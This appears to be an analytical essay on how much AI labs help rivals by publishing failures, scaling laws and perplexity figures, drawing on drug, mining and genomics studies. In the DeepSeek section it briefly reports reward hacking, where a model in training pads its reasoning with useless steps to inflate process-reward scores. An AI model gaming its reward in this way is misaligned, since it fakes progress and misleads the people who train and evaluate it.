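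These numbers illustrate a simple model and don't measure losses in any real industry. The model assumes that the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, and that a dead end for one firm is a dead end for both. Neither assumption is generally true of AI, because several labs can use the same training method, and one lab may succeed where another failed.

Firms may also duplicate work even when they have the same information. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, model two firms that always agree on how promising a new method is. The firms still duplicate too much research if patents protect the winner and one firm is better at using the method, but not if there is no patent protection. Patents offer AI labs little protection for training methods, so this duplication may be a smaller problem in AI.

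### How drug companies react to a rival's failed trial

Drug companies have to register their clinical trials, and they usually announce when they abandon a drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used these records to find out whether companies learn from each other's failures. The study covers more than 10,600 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Phase II is typically the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

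Krieger compared how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when no competitor had recently failed.

| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate of dropping projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
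| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

Companies reacted most strongly when the failed drug closely matched their own. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked the same way, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Most companies still carried on. On average, companies dropped 1.2 percent of projects per quarter, so a 109 percent increase raises the rate to only about 2.5 percent. Companies with a drug in phase III, the final stage of trials, didn't respond noticeably to phase II failures, presumably because they trusted their own results more. A failure in another disease also had little effect if many other companies were still testing the same mechanism. Where few companies were developing drugs for a disease,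 the failure of a rival drug with a different mechanism made the remaining companies more likely to continue, since they had one less competitor.

Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. To check for this, Krieger looked separately at projects that were probably too young to have finished their own trials, and found similar effects.

Companies that were ahead reacted at least as strongly as those behind. Krieger compared projects that had entered phase II before the failed competitor, after it or at about the same time. The three groups responded similarly, with the largest response from projects that had entered before the competitor. This is evidence that leaders, too, pay attention to published failures.

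But the study measures how companies reacted, and a company can make the wrong decision. Krieger roughly estimates that companies would have dropped 5 percent fewer projects without this learning, and that it redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. The data can't show how many of the dropped drugs would have worked.

AI labs have no equivalent of a clinical trial registry, so a lab may never find out that a competitor tried the same idea, let alone that the idea failed. A drug company, by contrast, knows which competitors are testing its mechanism and usually hears when they stop.

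### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek published some of its failures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, includes a short section on its unsuccessful attempts to use process reward models and tree search.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model for its final answer or for each step of its reasoning. With process rewards, as *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) explains, the total reward is

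*r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T*,

where each *r* is the score for one of *T* steps. A second model, the process reward model, usually assigns the scores. This should help a model learn from a solution that starts well and goes wrong only at the end.

DeepSeek reported three problems. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is correct. The model in training also learns to exploit flaws in the scoring, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. For example, if each correct step earns one point, a model can double its reward for a five-step solution by adding five correct but useless steps. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that such repetition can earn high scores.

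For R1's reasoning training, DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer, ran the code and enforced a format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1.

Tree search explores many possible continuations of a solution and concentrates on those it estimates are promising. It works well in board games, but DeepSeek found that text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves. Limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and training a second model to judge unfinished solutions was difficult.

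Other researchers ran into similar obstacles. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), published two months after R1, names reward hacking as one of the most critical challenges for process reward models. It also says that human labeling of steps is prohibitively expensive and that the computation needed for tree search rises steeply as the tree grows. The paper supports DeepSeek's explanation but does not replicate its experiments.

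DeepSeek cautioned that its failures didn't prove these approaches couldn't work, and later research suggests the caution was justified for process rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey published nine months after R1, lists several training methods that use process rewards. One, for writing code, makes the reward for good reasoning depend on whether the code works. Another proposal, cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), bases the reward on the lowest step score instead of the sum, so a model gains nothing by padding its reasoning with extra steps.

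In 2024, before R1, DeepSeek successfully combined tree search with reinforcement learning in a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Software can check such proofs automatically, which makes bad continuations much easier to reject than in ordinary prose.

DeepSeek's report was probably most useful to developers trying to work out how OpenAI had built o1. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2023 that process reward models were better than outcome-based ones at choosing among a model's answers, so a newcomer might well have started with process reward models. A lab that had already built a reasoning model had less to learn from the report. But here a trailing developer published the failures, and any leader still considering either approach could also learn from them.

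### Failures that depend on scale

A longer version of the R1 paper explains that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning, R1's central method, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on a difficult mathematics exam. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to larger models. A developer that could afford only the smaller ones might have reported, in good faith, that reinforcement learning didn't improve reasoning.

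One likely reason is that a model has to produce some correct answers before a developer can reward it for them. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each get 16 attempts at a problem. If the strong model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, it gets at least one correct answer 81 percent of the time. If the weak model succeeds in one attempt out of 10,000, it does so 0.16 percent of the time, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

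A method can also fail at large scale but work at small scale, as in the earlier example of a text filter that stops helping only in large models. Published failures are therefore most reliable for developers working at a scale similar to the publisher's. Developers far behind a leader have more time to save than its close rivals do, but the leader's failures are less likely to apply to them.

A usable report of a failure has to let readers judge whether it applies to them. It should give the size of the model, the amount of data and compute, the exact version of the method, the number of settings tried, and the standard method's results for comparison, including how much they vary between runs. DeepSeek's section on process rewards and tree search explains why the company thought these methods failed, but includes almost none of these details.

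The most useful addition would be results at several model sizes. Suppose a new method scores 3 points below the standard one at 1 billion parameters, 2 points below at 3 billion and 1 point below at 10 billion. If the lab reported only the last result, the method would look like a failure, but a reader who saw all three might expect it to catch up at around 30 billion.

This much detail can reveal something more valuable than the failed result. To show that a new method did worse than its standard one, a lab has to describe the standard one, which may be exactly what its rivals want to know. A vague report reveals less, but readers are more likely to misapply it.

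Publishing a failure helps competitors less when the failed method has little commercial value. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. When the team tested them for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team said it would put less work into them. This result could help other safety researchers plan their own work, but it would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model.

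## When a lab publishes a map of the field

A field map should save readers more searching than a report of failed experiments, because it shows them where to look as well as where not to. The best evidence on who uses such maps comes from gold mining and medicine, where public agencies and universities drew the maps and every firm could read them.

### Satellite images and gold deposits

In 1972, NASA began photographing the Earth's land surface with Landsat satellites. Geologists can use the images to find faults and other features that often lie near gold. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) studied how gold discoveries changed after Landsat mapped a region.

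If NASA had mapped the most promising regions first, those regions would have produced more gold even without the maps. Nagaraj got around this problem by using accidents, unrelated to gold, that left some regions without usable images for longer than others. Clouds hid the ground in some images, and *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015), an earlier draft, also mentions technical failures.

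Landsat nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries. New entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent, while established firms' share fell.

But seniors probably found more gold too. Suppose firms had been making 100 discoveries in a given period, and the total doubled. Juniors would go from 10 discoveries to 50, and seniors from 90 to 150. Although juniors would make five times as many discoveries as before and seniors only 1.7 times as many, seniors would add 60 discoveries and juniors only 40.

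Nagaraj argues that public data helps entrants by making investments less uncertain. A large mining company can pay for its own surveys, while a small one may have to drill with very little information. The same could be true of a small AI developer that can't afford hundreds of test runs. But drilling a promising site costs far less than training a frontier model, so a small mining company can act on a map more easily than a small AI developer can.

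NASA also wasn't looking for gold, so the study shows which readers gained from a free map but not how much a mining company would have lost by publishing its own.

### Cancer genomes and drug trials

Drug development may be a closer comparison because it is expensive. In *Charted Territory*, Kao (2023) studied large public projects that sequenced the genes of hundreds of tumors to find which genes mutate in which cancers. A drug company can use the results to decide which patients a drug might help.

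Kao followed 30,223 gene-cancer pairs from 2004 to 2016, using results from 168 mapping studies. Most of these studies sequenced every gene instead of picking promising ones, so Kao could compare genes in the same cancer before and after a study reported a mutation in one of them.

Before such a report, a combination had about a 1.4 percent chance per year of attracting a privately funded phase II trial. The report raised this by 0.94 percentage points, or 66 percent. Trials without private funding showed no clear increase. Companies responded more to mutations likely to drive a cancer's growth, which raised the chance of a trial by 154 percent, than to mutations that were probably harmless, which raised it by 38 percent.

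Some companies could act on the maps faster than others because they were already testing relevant drugs. In 2011, one project linked ovarian cancer to mutations in the BRCA genes. Several companies were already testing drugs called PARP inhibitors against breast cancers with these mutations. A company that has tested a drug for one disease can often skip animal studies and early safety trials when it tries the drug on a related disease.

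Kao therefore compared trials of previously tested drugs with trials of new ones. Kao also compared trials by how much genetic information the companies funding them already had.

| Type of private trial | Yearly chance before the map | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New use of a tested drug | 1.0% | 0.63 | 63.6% |
| Novel drug | 0.5% | 0.33 | 63.5% |
| Company with little genetic information | 1.2% | 0.63 | 51% |
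| Company with a lot of genetic information | 0.3% | 0.25 | 89% |

Kao concludes that the maps gave more help to companies with tested drugs and to companies with little genetic information of their own. Both conclusions hold only if gains are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, tested and novel drugs gained equally, and companies that already had a lot of information gained more.

The measure of prior information is also rough. Kao counted a company as well informed if it had published more gene-sequencing papers than the median company before 2004 and had run more trials than the median in the same cancer. A company that sequenced genes without publishing the results would count as poorly informed.

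The study is still good evidence that a map can help both kinds of company at once. A company with a tested drug is like a lab with a large stock of chips, because it can act on new information while others are still preparing. But competitors without a tested drug also started more trials, so the head start didn't drive them out.

Kao estimates that $2 billion of public mapping leads to about four additional cancer drugs, worth $4 billion to the companies that sell them. If a single company paid for such a map and published it, its competitors might well develop most of the drugs. A frontier lab that pays for its own research faces this problem, though NASA and the cancer projects did not.

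### When a map draws everyone to the same spot

A map can also make its readers worse off. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when data directs everyone to a project that is good but not the best. The title refers to an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has five possible projects. One is worth 100, one is worth 45 and three are worth nothing. Five labs each try a project, see one another's results and then choose again. If they know nothing at the start, they can each try a different project. They earn an average of 29 each in the first round, and in the second they all choose the best project and earn 100 each.

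Suppose a map reveals the project worth 45. The other four are worth 25 on average, so a lab that explores one of them gives up an average of 20 in the first round. In return, it raises the chance that somebody finds the best project by a quarter, which is worth about 14 to it in the second round. Every lab does better by taking the safe 45 and hoping that another lab will explore, so none of them explores.

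| What the map reveals | First round | Second round | Total per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 100 | 129 |
| The project worth 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| One of the worthless projects | 36 | 100 | 136 |

In an online experiment run in December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that revealing the value of an enticing project lowered participants' payoffs and reduced the number of breakthroughs. Participants left more of the exploring to each other, so the group produced less new information.

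The same pattern appears in genetic research. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with promising genetic targets in early data were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which early efforts had failed. Some diseases might attract early research because they are easier. To account for this, the study used the fact that some human genes are cheaper to study because mice have similar ones, and scientists tend to collect data on those genes first. Competition between researchers weakened the streetlight effect but didn't remove it.

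Publishing a map could protect a leader by crowding rivals into the decent approach it highlights. If the leader privately knows of a better approach, rivals that follow the map will stay behind, when they might have found the better approach if they had known less. The leader can do this without deception, by publishing older results and keeping recent ones secret. But a leader that relies on the same map can also miss a better approach, giving an outsider who ignores the map a chance to overtake everyone.

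### Scaling laws as maps

The best-known maps in AI are scaling laws. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many small models and found that prediction error fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. If a developer divides its compute well, its error is proportional to

*C^(−0.05)*,

where *C* is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent.

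The paper gave readers a reason to expect that larger models would be better, and it showed that the exact shape of a model mattered little, so they could skip many experiments. It also gave a rule for dividing a compute budget, under which a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. By the end of 2021, AI21 Labs had trained a model with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia one with 530 billion. These three models were trained on about as much text as GPT-3 or slightly less.

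In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that the large language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The paper drew on more than 400 training runs and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times as much compute should increase each about 3.2 times. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model and did better across a wide range of tests.

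For about two years, several of the richest developers made a similar mistake. The 2020 paper may have led them to search where it was easiest to look, though GPT-3's success alone could have persuaded them to build bigger models.

Hoffmann and colleagues' correction was useful at almost any compute budget. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter. A lab with one five-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute should therefore train a model with about 3 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens. If it copied GPT-3's proportions, the model would have about 11 billion parameters and train on 18 billion tokens. That model would probably be worse, and it would cost over three times as much to run.

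A small lab could hardly have paid for hundreds of training runs to learn this, so without the paper it might never have found out. Large labs could also use the paper, but they could afford similar studies of their own.

Training the largest models on the curve takes far more money. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run 100 times as large would take 800,000 newer chips for months, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. Even a leader could therefore predict results for larger models than it could afford to train.

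Scaling laws also help developers test new methods. A developer can train a series of increasingly large models with its standard method, fit a curve to their errors and see how much compute a new method saves. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a "simple scaling approach" to training in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 and tests changes on a series of models in this way.

Much smaller companies do this too. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic claimed to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and reported better predictions than any open model of the same kind. Magic made these measurements itself and has an interest in the result. If they hold up, a company with good methods of its own can act on a map of this kind without a huge stock of chips.

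A lab can also publish a scaling curve without the detail that competitors most want. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted most technical details but included a graph of how well its models predicted the company's own code. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's result from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The graph gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so rivals learned that OpenAI could forecast the result of a large run, but not how large the run was.

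### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a much longer series of results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to November 22, that developers should track how well their models predict text and agree on common limits.

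The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text before a developer trains it for particular tasks. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

*−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard. The table converts the other scores in the same way. OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase, and Microsoft later tested one of its models on the same data.

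| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model at about 0.76. He expects more such jumps between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

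The scores are only loosely linked to these abilities. Many other things improved between GPT-3.5 and the 0.76 model, including the training that follows pretraining. Pachocki himself points out that letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable without changing its log-perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more useful.

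Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more important. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, argued that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. But a company can release something valuable if it expects a greater benefit in return, as OpenAI says it did in its post.

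### Microsoft's reply and the problem of comparison

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, supported OpenAI's decision and gave the score for MAI-2 Base. He said it was in the same range as the score for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Suleyman considered the scores directly comparable because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set and its model splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's.

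Microsoft is an unusual competitor. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft is OpenAI's main cloud partner and a shareholder, with a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

Other labs would find a comparison much harder. Suppose one model splits a passage into 80 tokens and another splits it into 100. If both have a total error of 80 nats on the passage, the first scores 1.0 per token and the second 0.8. The second looks better only because its error is divided among more tokens. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which converts the total error to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. If the passage is 400 bytes long, both models score about 0.29.

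The test data is still a problem. A model that trained on a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's codebase than an equally good model that trained mainly on books. Labs can't easily share a private test set either, because a model that has seen the answers in training will get a misleadingly good score. OpenAI accepts that differences in data make comparison difficult but thinks labs can find ways to deal with them.

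Even OpenAI's own series may not be perfectly consistent. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and critics asked whether the graph corrects for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement.

Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have replied with figures of its own. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legal quiet period until December 14, which may have made new disclosures risky. It had also said it preferred to track what models can do. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, though it is unclear whether they were responding to OpenAI.

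### What a rival can learn from the curve

A lab that knows what happened at 0.76 has a reason to aim for a similar level of prediction, and the range from 0.68 to 0.70 gives it a second target. But a lab without OpenAI's test set can't tell when it has reached either.

OpenAI's graph shows a steep improvement in 2026, which is also evidence that investing in pretraining still improves models. Many people had come to doubt this. Transformer recounts that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5, a very large model, seemed to support them in February 2025. A well-funded lab that had cut its pretraining budget might now raise it, much as a lab might return to a dismissed approach after a rival made it work.

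Developers that already believed in pretraining had less to learn. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June speech, said that "the scaling laws are holding." According to Exame, Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2, evidently the model in Suleyman's reply, on 16,000 chips over 38 days in August and September. OpenAI's November post came too late to influence the decision to pretrain it.

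Microsoft learned its own rank, which is more precise information than any other rival got. MAI-2 Base is ahead of GPT-4 and behind the model that began solving open problems. Microsoft and investors can now judge whether the company's spending has brought it closer to OpenAI.

By contrast, any developer with enough hardware can compare itself with an open model, because it can run the model on any text. Magic and Microsoft both compared themselves with DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Microsoft claims its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. An open model is therefore a more useful reference point for a small developer than a score on OpenAI's private code.

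Even an exact rank doesn't show how long it would take to catch up. Pachocki notes that no model can reach a score of 0, because some of the text is unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low the score can go. Suppose, with an invented curve, that the part of the score above this floor *E* is proportional to *C^(−0.1)*. To get from 0.819 to 0.76 with its current methods, Microsoft would have to multiply its compute by

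*((0.819 − E) / (0.76 − E))^10*.

Closing the same gap would take about twice as much compute if the floor is 0, nearly five times as much if it is 0.4, and about 23 times as much if it is 0.6, which could be more than Microsoft can afford.

Better methods could replace some of that compute, but the post describes none and gives no model sizes, training budgets or recipes. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems that helped design the models. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute, so a rival trying to match the result wouldn't know whether to hire more researchers or buy more chips.

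## Whether the lead grew as labs published less

If trailing developers catch up mainly by reading leaders' papers, they should have fallen further behind since leading labs began publishing less. Testing this requires evidence on how much the labs disclosed and how far ahead they were over the same years.

### How much less the labs disclose

By February 2024, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of papers by lab. It covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 and splits the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half for OpenAI.

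| Company | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but they also point out that it now builds Gemini as well as doing research. Researchers who spend the year on a product may have fewer papers to publish.

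The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much a lab discloses. The dataset seems to lack OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers it does include have 17,709 citations in total. Labs also disclose a lot outside papers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 180 publications from OpenAI and 424 articles from its website.

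A July 2026 preprint by Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis looked at 317 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more. Of these, 166 had never led a published paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. The study leaves out Google, which publishes far more than the other labs in the table. It includes OpenAI, which received the largest share of the companies' citations, 39.4 percent. The preprint shows that most AI companies publish very little, but it does not show that they used to publish more.

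There is clearer evidence that companies are disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100, and the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But adding companies could not have lowered Meta's own score, which fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

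The index also covers information that would hardly help a rival, such as how a company monitors the use of its models. But companies are most secretive about training data and compute, which a rival would very much like to know about. Analytics Drift, a technology news site, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing the dataset size and training time of their latest models.

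### How far behind trailing developers are

Most estimates of the lead compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones up to October 2025 and have been about four months behind since January 2026. Its estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

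*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also finds that open models have been closing the gap, based on scores from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. But an open model could win votes with clear, friendly answers while remaining worse at difficult research.

Microsoft's comparison of MAI-Base-2 with the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and suggests a pretraining lag of less than a year. But Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, so its experience may not be typical of other trailing developers.

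These estimates don't show trailing developers falling far behind as the leaders published less. Over a longer period, the gap even seems to have shrunk. Meta took about two years to match GPT-3, while DeepSeek followed o1 within four months, even though OpenAI had disclosed much less about o1. But far fewer companies were trying to build large language models in 2020, when GPT-3 came out, so the faster response to o1 may have had little to do with disclosure.

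Open models are also an imperfect stand-in for trailing developers. Google and OpenAI have released open models, and if one of these were the best open model, the measured gap would partly be between leaders. A trailing developer might keep its best model closed, which would make it look further behind than it is.

One strong or late release could account for much of the change from three months to four. Recent estimates can also be too low if they include only closed models that an open model has already matched. A closed model that stays unmatched for a year would then be missing from the average for that whole year.

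### What a nearly steady lag can hide

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the lag should have grown. In that model, a follower that keeps pace with the leader has a calendar lag of

*s/δ*,

where *s* is the share of the follower's progress that it borrows and *δ* is again the monthly rate of diffusion. Suppose the lag is three months, papers carry half of all diffusion, and leaders stop publishing altogether. If nothing else changes, *δ* halves and the lag eventually doubles to six months. For a follower that had been borrowing 80 percent of its progress, the lag would already be about 5.4 months after a year.

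By the same reasoning, a rise in the lead from three months to four would mean diffusion had weakened by a quarter. If nothing else changed, the small rise is some evidence that papers aren't the source of most of the knowledge trailing developers borrow, though leaders do still publish some research.

The table shows how other changes could hide the loss of half of all diffusion. The last column, catch-up time, is the lead itself.

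| Situation (all numbers invented) | Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders publish | 20% | 3 months | 6 months |
| Leaders stop, nothing else changes | 20% | 6 months | 12 months |
| Leaders stop, follower triples its own research | 60% | 3 months | 3.8 months |
| Leaders stop, distillation replaces papers | 20% | 3 months | 6 months |

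In the third row, the calendar lag is the same as before, but the lead is over a third shorter because the follower depends less on having someone to copy. Epoch AI's figures measure the calendar lag, so they might not show a change like this.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If leading models improve by one point a month on some test, a follower three months behind is three points behind. If progress speeds up to two points a month, the same lag leaves the follower six points behind, and a lag of four months leaves it eight points behind.

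### What insiders know first

A lab may have a result for months before it releases a model that uses it, and lags measured between public releases leave out those months. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also had an early form of its reasoning work, Q\*, by November 2023, ten months before it announced o1. DeepSeek's R1 therefore came at least fourteen months after OpenAI's first known results.

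Buck and Anders think competition now makes companies release models much sooner after finishing them. This could make the lead appear to have grown when it had shrunk. For example, if the delay before release fell from seven months to one while the public lag rose from three months to four, the full lag would have fallen from ten months to five.

Buck, whose views the post gives, also guesses that working at a frontier lab like OpenAI or Anthropic would be about as informative as a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The AI company employees he asked tended to give similar answers.

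The estimate is for a researcher who often talks to lab employees and hears industry gossip. A developer without those contacts would probably be further behind. The estimate also counts only information that helps make AI safe. Buck considers algorithms and model architecture the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, but they may be the most important kind for a rival company.

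According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws when DeepMind published them in 2022. If so, those close rivals learned little from the paper, and it mainly helped developers that couldn't afford such a study. This supports the view that disclosure mainly helps trailing developers, at least for results that several leaders are likely to find on their own.

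### How much depends on private methods

Publishing less can protect a lead only if the leader's private methods are an important part of it. In the MIT study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how important those methods are. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

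The study estimates the equation

*Y = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε*,

where *Y* is a model's score on a log-odds scale and *C* is its training compute. The term *δ* captures improvements that all developers share in a given period, *ν* captures the advantage of a particular developer, and *ε* captures everything else about a particular model. (This *δ* has nothing to do with the one in Gan's model.)

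Any of these effects can be expressed as an equivalent change in compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises *Y* by 0.789, and shared progress between the first and last periods raises it by 0.692. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

Developer-specific advantages explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. If that is right, how much leaders publish has little effect on their lead, because rivals are held back mainly by a lack of chips. The lead would then probably stay steady whichever developers gain most from papers.

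The frontier result probably exaggerates the role of compute. It is based on a comparison between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B, the study's best model from before October 2023, in which GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2 70B, in March 2023. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean GPT-4.5 used only about 200 times as much. The compute figures for many closed models are also estimates by outsiders, though Mertens and colleagues found similar patterns when they left out the least certain estimates.

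Compute alone also can't easily explain a lag of only a few months. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to reach the leader's current level. If the developers of the best open models have that little compute, better or borrowed methods must be making up most of the difference.

The developer-specific term also includes the effects of good engineering, better data and training on stronger models' outputs, so it doesn't isolate secret methods. Microsoft's models appear to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, but some of Microsoft's small models were trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. The advantages estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study therefore finds private advantages across the industry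 but doesn't show that either of these two labs has one.

One regression result does fit the idea that secrecy slowed the spread of knowledge. The shared progress term was 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for July 2024 to March 2025, so all of the measured shared progress had arrived by the end of the first period. But the study leaves out reasoning models, which were the main advance of late 2024, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate later gain. The term also doesn't distinguish between what developers learned from papers and what they learned in other ways.

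### What else changed at the same time

Trailing developers may have turned from papers to distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, so the exchanges could be very useful, depending on what they contained. But these are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved.

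Buck and Anders think that developers of open models have probably used a lot of distillation, so the capability gap understates how far behind their algorithms are. Trailing developers could therefore be falling behind in methods, as one would expect if they had lost access to important papers, while the measured lead in capability stays steady because they train on the outputs of leading models.

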